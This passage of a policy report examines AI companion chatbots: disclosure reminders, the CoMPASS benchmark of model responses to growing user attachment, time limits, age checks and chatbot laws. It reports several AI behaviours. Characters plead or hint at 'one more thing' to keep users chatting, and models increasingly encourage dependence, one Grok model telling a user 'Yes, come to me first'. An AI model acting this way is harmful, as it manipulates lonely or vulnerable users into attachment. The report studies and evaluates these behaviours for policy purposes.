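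Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who reviewed the research in a 2026 commentary, doubt that reminding users a chatbot is not human protects them. In an interview in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo pointed out that people who feel close to chatbots generally know that the chatbots are not human. Many confide in them for that reason, so a reminder could encourage them to disclose more and grow more attached. It could also sadden someone who has nobody else.

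She is most concerned that a suicidal user might respond to a reminder by wanting to join the character in its own reality. According to UWM's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. The case is a reason to word and time reminders carefully, but it does not show that a reminder has ever caused a death. The researchers say the risk probably depends on what the user is talking about.

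Some evidence also counts against the prediction that reminders increase disclosure. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that the effect was modest but appeared even among people who knew the chatbot was not human. Introducing a chatbot as a chatbot might therefore make people slightly more reserved, although a reminder that interrupts a painful conversation could have a different effect. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning users of companion chatbots to different reminders and measuring their attachment and distress.

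Disclosure is much more clearly useful for people who do not know they are talking to an AI, as Thongbue Wongbandue's case suggests. The UK experiment hardly tested this, because nearly all its participants knew they were talking to one.

### Claimed feelings, human contact and goodbyes

Developers can also change what the character does. A character that never claims to love or miss its user encourages a one-sided bond less. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking did not make the AI more helpful, so users might lose little practical help if developers limited it. But a rule against only extravagant declarations of love would still allow the moderately warm version, to which people grew most attached. The trial also changed many behaviours together, so it cannot show how much claims of feeling matter by themselves.

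A character could also encourage its users to see other people. It might ask whether a friend knows about a problem the user has described, or help the user write to that friend. This seems sensible, but there is little evidence on whether users then contact anyone. The advice could hurt someone who has just explained that they have no friends, and users would soon find it easy to ignore a character that repeated it mechanically.

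The evidence for plain goodbyes is better and comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. But a ban on guilt and pleading would miss the tactic that kept people chatting longest, which was hinting that there was one more thing to say. JCOTS proposes a broader rule that leaving a chat or deleting an account must not be harder than staying.

### The CoMPASS benchmark

Developers and regulators need a way to check whether a model keeps to such limits in a long conversation, because short tests can miss failures. In an earlier benchmark, AnthroBench, at least half the instances of most human-like behaviours appeared only after the first turn. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models with simulated users who grew steadily more attached.

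Each test works as follows.

1. Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four people, such as a student or a recently widowed retiree, who starts with an ordinary request.
2. Over as many as 12 turns, this simulated user treats the chatbot more and more as a person (anthropomorphism), expresses growing affection for it (attachment) or hands decisions over to it (dependency). Some simulated users do all three, and a control group does none. Those who escalate keep pressing when the chatbot resists.
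3. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, score every reply on seven signals, such as accepting the role of a substitute for human relationships. A score of 0 means the reply maintained a boundary, 1 is neutral, 2 is mildly encouraging and 3 is actively encouraging.
4. The overall score is the average of the scores for anthropomorphism, attachment and dependency. It leaves out one signal, on which the judges agreed too little.

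The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. The table shows the average scores from the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, across all conditions.

| Model | Overall score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
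| Grok Fast (older version) | 0.99 |

Six of the eight models encouraged the user significantly more when all three kinds of pressure increased together than in the control conversations. The exceptions were the two Claude models. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than size and that companies could improve their models' scores.

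Every average in the table is below 1, the neutral point, so even the worst model did not encourage attachment in its typical reply. Singh and colleagues interpret scores above 1 in some conditions as active support for the behaviour, though on their scale such a score could be barely above neutral. The rise in scores within conversations is more worrying. Under combined pressure, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn. One Grok model told a user who was becoming dependent on it, "Yes, come to me first".

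The two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order but disagreed on how far apart they were. The worst model's score was 7.1 times the best model's when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was. In ten of 24 comparisons between a single kind of pressure and the control, the judges disagreed about whether the model had become significantly more encouraging. The ranking is therefore useful, but a model could meet a regulator's pass mark with one judge and miss it with the other.

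Claude models did best on the test, but Claude also played the users and served as the main judge. The ranking from GPT-5.2 makes biased scoring an unlikely explanation, but Claude models may still have found users played by Claude easier to handle. No humans scored the replies. The benchmark measures only how general assistants respond to pressure, so it doesn't test how a companion behaves when it is the first to declare love.

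### Break reminders and time limits

Break reminders are meant to reduce use by giving people a moment to reconsider. No trial seems to have tested them on users of AI characters. California and several other states require them only for minors and only every three hours, but Character.AI's users typically spent about two hours a day on the platform, so a typical user would never see one. Someone who chatted for longer than three hours would see the reminder but could dismiss it with a tap.

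Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, a comparison of three state laws, notes that California's law applies to "continuing" interactions without explaining whether the time count restarts after a few minutes away from the screen. Counting total time over a day would solve this, but the company would then have to track each person's use.

A time limit does more than a reminder because the user cannot dismiss it. The case for limits is mostly indirect. The MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found only a correlation between heavier ChatGPT use and loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatting can be pleasant and still leave people lonelier. Neither study shows that cutting off a heavy user would help.

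An abrupt limit could distress users who are attached to a character, as outages do, and someone cut off in a crisis may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. A limit that tightened gradually over several weeks and never ended a conversation about suicide would reduce these risks.

### Parental controls and age checks

The main companies already offer parents some control. According to JCOTS, Google allows children under 13 to use its chatbot only through a parent's account, and Meta lets parents block particular characters and see the topics their teenagers discuss. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and gives a restricted version to those it believes are under 18.

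Parental controls can limit how often a child uses a character and what the character may do. But parents must find, learn and maintain different settings on each product. JCOTS heard that some controls do not work well, and outsiders have little information about how effective any of them are. Parents are also more likely to set up controls on a well-known assistant than on a companion app they have never heard of.

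Most protections for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. California's 2025 law applies its child protections only when the company actually knows a user's age, which gives companies an incentive not to ask. Oregon's law also covers users whom the company "has reason to believe" are minors. New York's new law requires age checks. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several methods, including one that does not rely on government identification, and delete the age data afterwards.

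Every method of checking age makes mistakes. A child can borrow an older sibling's account, and software that guesses age from someone's writing can treat a young-sounding adult as a child. Age is also only a rough guide to vulnerability, so even perfect checks would leave a grieving 40-year-old unprotected and restrict a 17-year-old who just wanted help with a story.

### Graduated intervention

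A graduated response becomes stronger as the danger increases. A character might first ask what is wrong, then offer a crisis line, then ask directly whether the user is safe and why they are reluctant to call. If the danger grew, a trained person could review the conversation and, as a last resort, contact a parent or the emergency services.

Laws have concentrated on referring users to crisis lines. But Nepal and colleagues found that general assistants already suggest outside help almost every time, and that many stop suggesting it once the user declines. Oregon's law addresses that later stage by requiring "additional intervention" if the user remains distressed, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not define the term.

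California's SB 1119, passed in September 2026, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing the company.

An alert can bring in someone able to act, as the school's alarm did for the 13-year-old girl in the suit against Google. But teenagers often confide in a character because they believe it will not tell anyone. Some may stop mentioning suicide once they know about the alerts, or move to an app that sends none. An alert could also harm a child whose parent is the source of the danger. Researchers could learn more about whether the benefits outweigh these harms by comparing emergency visits and suicide attempts before and after the law takes effect than by counting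 the alerts sent.

### What the laws require

American states have acted fastest. JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Most have similar provisions on disclosure, crisis referrals and minors, but the details differ. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares their rules on reminding users that they are talking to an AI. Colorado and Georgia require a reminder every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

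The table compares some of the main laws. For China, it describes the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice where a reasonable person would be misled; crisis protocol; break reminders for known minors | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation |
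| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | "Not human" notice at the start and every three hours, for all users; efforts to detect suicidal thoughts | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | Ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s; age checks | Attorney general, penalties of up to $25,000 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Reminders; for minors, limits on excessive praise, simulated romance and discouraging breaks | Lawsuits under consumer protection law |
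| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Ban on manipulative techniques and on exploiting vulnerable people, where significant harm is likely | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China, draft rules | Draft | Reminder after two hours; easy exit; checks for dependence; a person takes over when a user threatens suicide | Existing laws and regulators' orders |

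California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, requires a general notice only where "a reasonable person" would be misled. The EU's notice rule has an exception that likewise depends on what is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Both rules could miss the people who most need a notice, who may be less observant than that because of illness or age. Washington's law is more useful to them because it also bars chatbots from claiming to be human.

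New York requires companies to tell all users of AI companions that they are not communicating with a human. Higley's article quotes the law as also making companies say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted text in New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) doesn't require that statement, which is the part most likely to distress a lonely user.

New York's second law regulates chatbots' behaviour rather than their labels. The banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that courts could also shut down a chatbot or order a company to destroy data. A company might ignore a $25,000 fine, but not the loss of its product. The law also sets up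 a public website for complaints.

Article 5 protects adults as well as children and covers manipulation that no label would stop. But it would be hard to apply to an ordinary AI companion, because regulators would have to show that a technique seriously distorted someone's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm, and each clinging message may do very little. China's draft would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence as they chat. This could identify users in trouble before a crisis, but it has the same problems with accuracy and privacy as any attempt to detect overreliance.

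No one has yet measured how these laws affect users' attachment, wellbeing or safety. The UK experiment tested the reasoning behind Article 50 rather than the law itself, and found no benefit for people who already knew they were talking to an AI. Starting in July 2027, California companies must send annual reports to the state that include the number of crisis referrals they made. A rise in referrals could mean more distressed users, better detection or more false alarms.

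California's newer law requires independent audits and yearly assessments of risks to children, which should produce better information. Researchers could also learn from differences between states by comparing teenagers in Washington, who will get a reminder every hour, with those in Idaho, who will get one every three hours. But that comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest rule everywhere, which the Future of Privacy Forum thinks some may do for convenience.

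### Free expression

Laws that restrict what a character may say could violate users' rights, even if chatbots themselves have no rights. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak, and JCOTS notes that this could limit how far states can control chatbot design.

Requirements for short factual notices are the easiest to defend in court, since American courts have long let states require plain, uncontroversial facts in advertising. "This is not a human" fits that description better than a statement about what an AI can feel, which some philosophers would dispute. Rules on tone are harder to defend. Washington's law does not define "excessive praise", so a cautious company might stop its chatbot from congratulating a student at all.

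Vague rules can also do harm. Washington forbids chatbots to encourage minors to withhold information from "trusted adults", a phrase the law does not define. Confiding in adults is good advice in most homes, but the rule could make a chatbot hesitate to tell an abused child to keep an escape plan secret. JCOTS recommends that laws target design features rather than content. This would work well for time limits and account deletion, but affection, like sycophancy, is not clearly one or the other.

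### Privacy in age checks

A company that wants to identify the children among its users has to check the adults too. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would require every user of an AI companion to create an account and verify their age. For someone who discusses sexuality or an abusive marriage, this could link their real name to those conversations. The data taken from Muah.AI shows how damaging that could be.

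Deleting age data after the check, as New York requires, reduces the danger, and so does having a separate service confirm only that someone is over 18. Guessing age from conversations avoids the need for identity documents but requires the company to analyse those conversations. Applying the same protections to everyone would make age checks unnecessary. That makes sense for honest answers and easy exits, which adults have no reason to give up, but extending every protection to adults would restrict those who want a romantic companion.

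### Adults' right to choose

Many adults know their companion is an AI and want it anyway. They may be housebound, bereaved or simply happier with it. A government that lets adults marry unwisely needs a good reason to forbid them AI companions. The evidence that companions cause harm on average is too weak to justify a ban, although trials such as Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) were too short to rule out harm from years of heavy use.

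Respect for users' choices does not justify designs that deceive or pressure them. A user has not chosen freely if a character falsely claims to be human when asked, or pleads with them to stay when they try to leave. Rules can prohibit both practices and still allow affectionate companions. The harder cases involve people who chose a companion freely but later developed an attachment or delusion that made it difficult to stop.

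JCOTS suggests a compromise in which chatbots start with little flattery and no romance, and adults can turn these features on through an account. Few people change default settings, so this would probably protect many who become attached without meaning to, like the Glasgow participants who came to a chatbot for practical help. It would do little for people who want a romantic partner, and their accounts would record that they had turned romance on.
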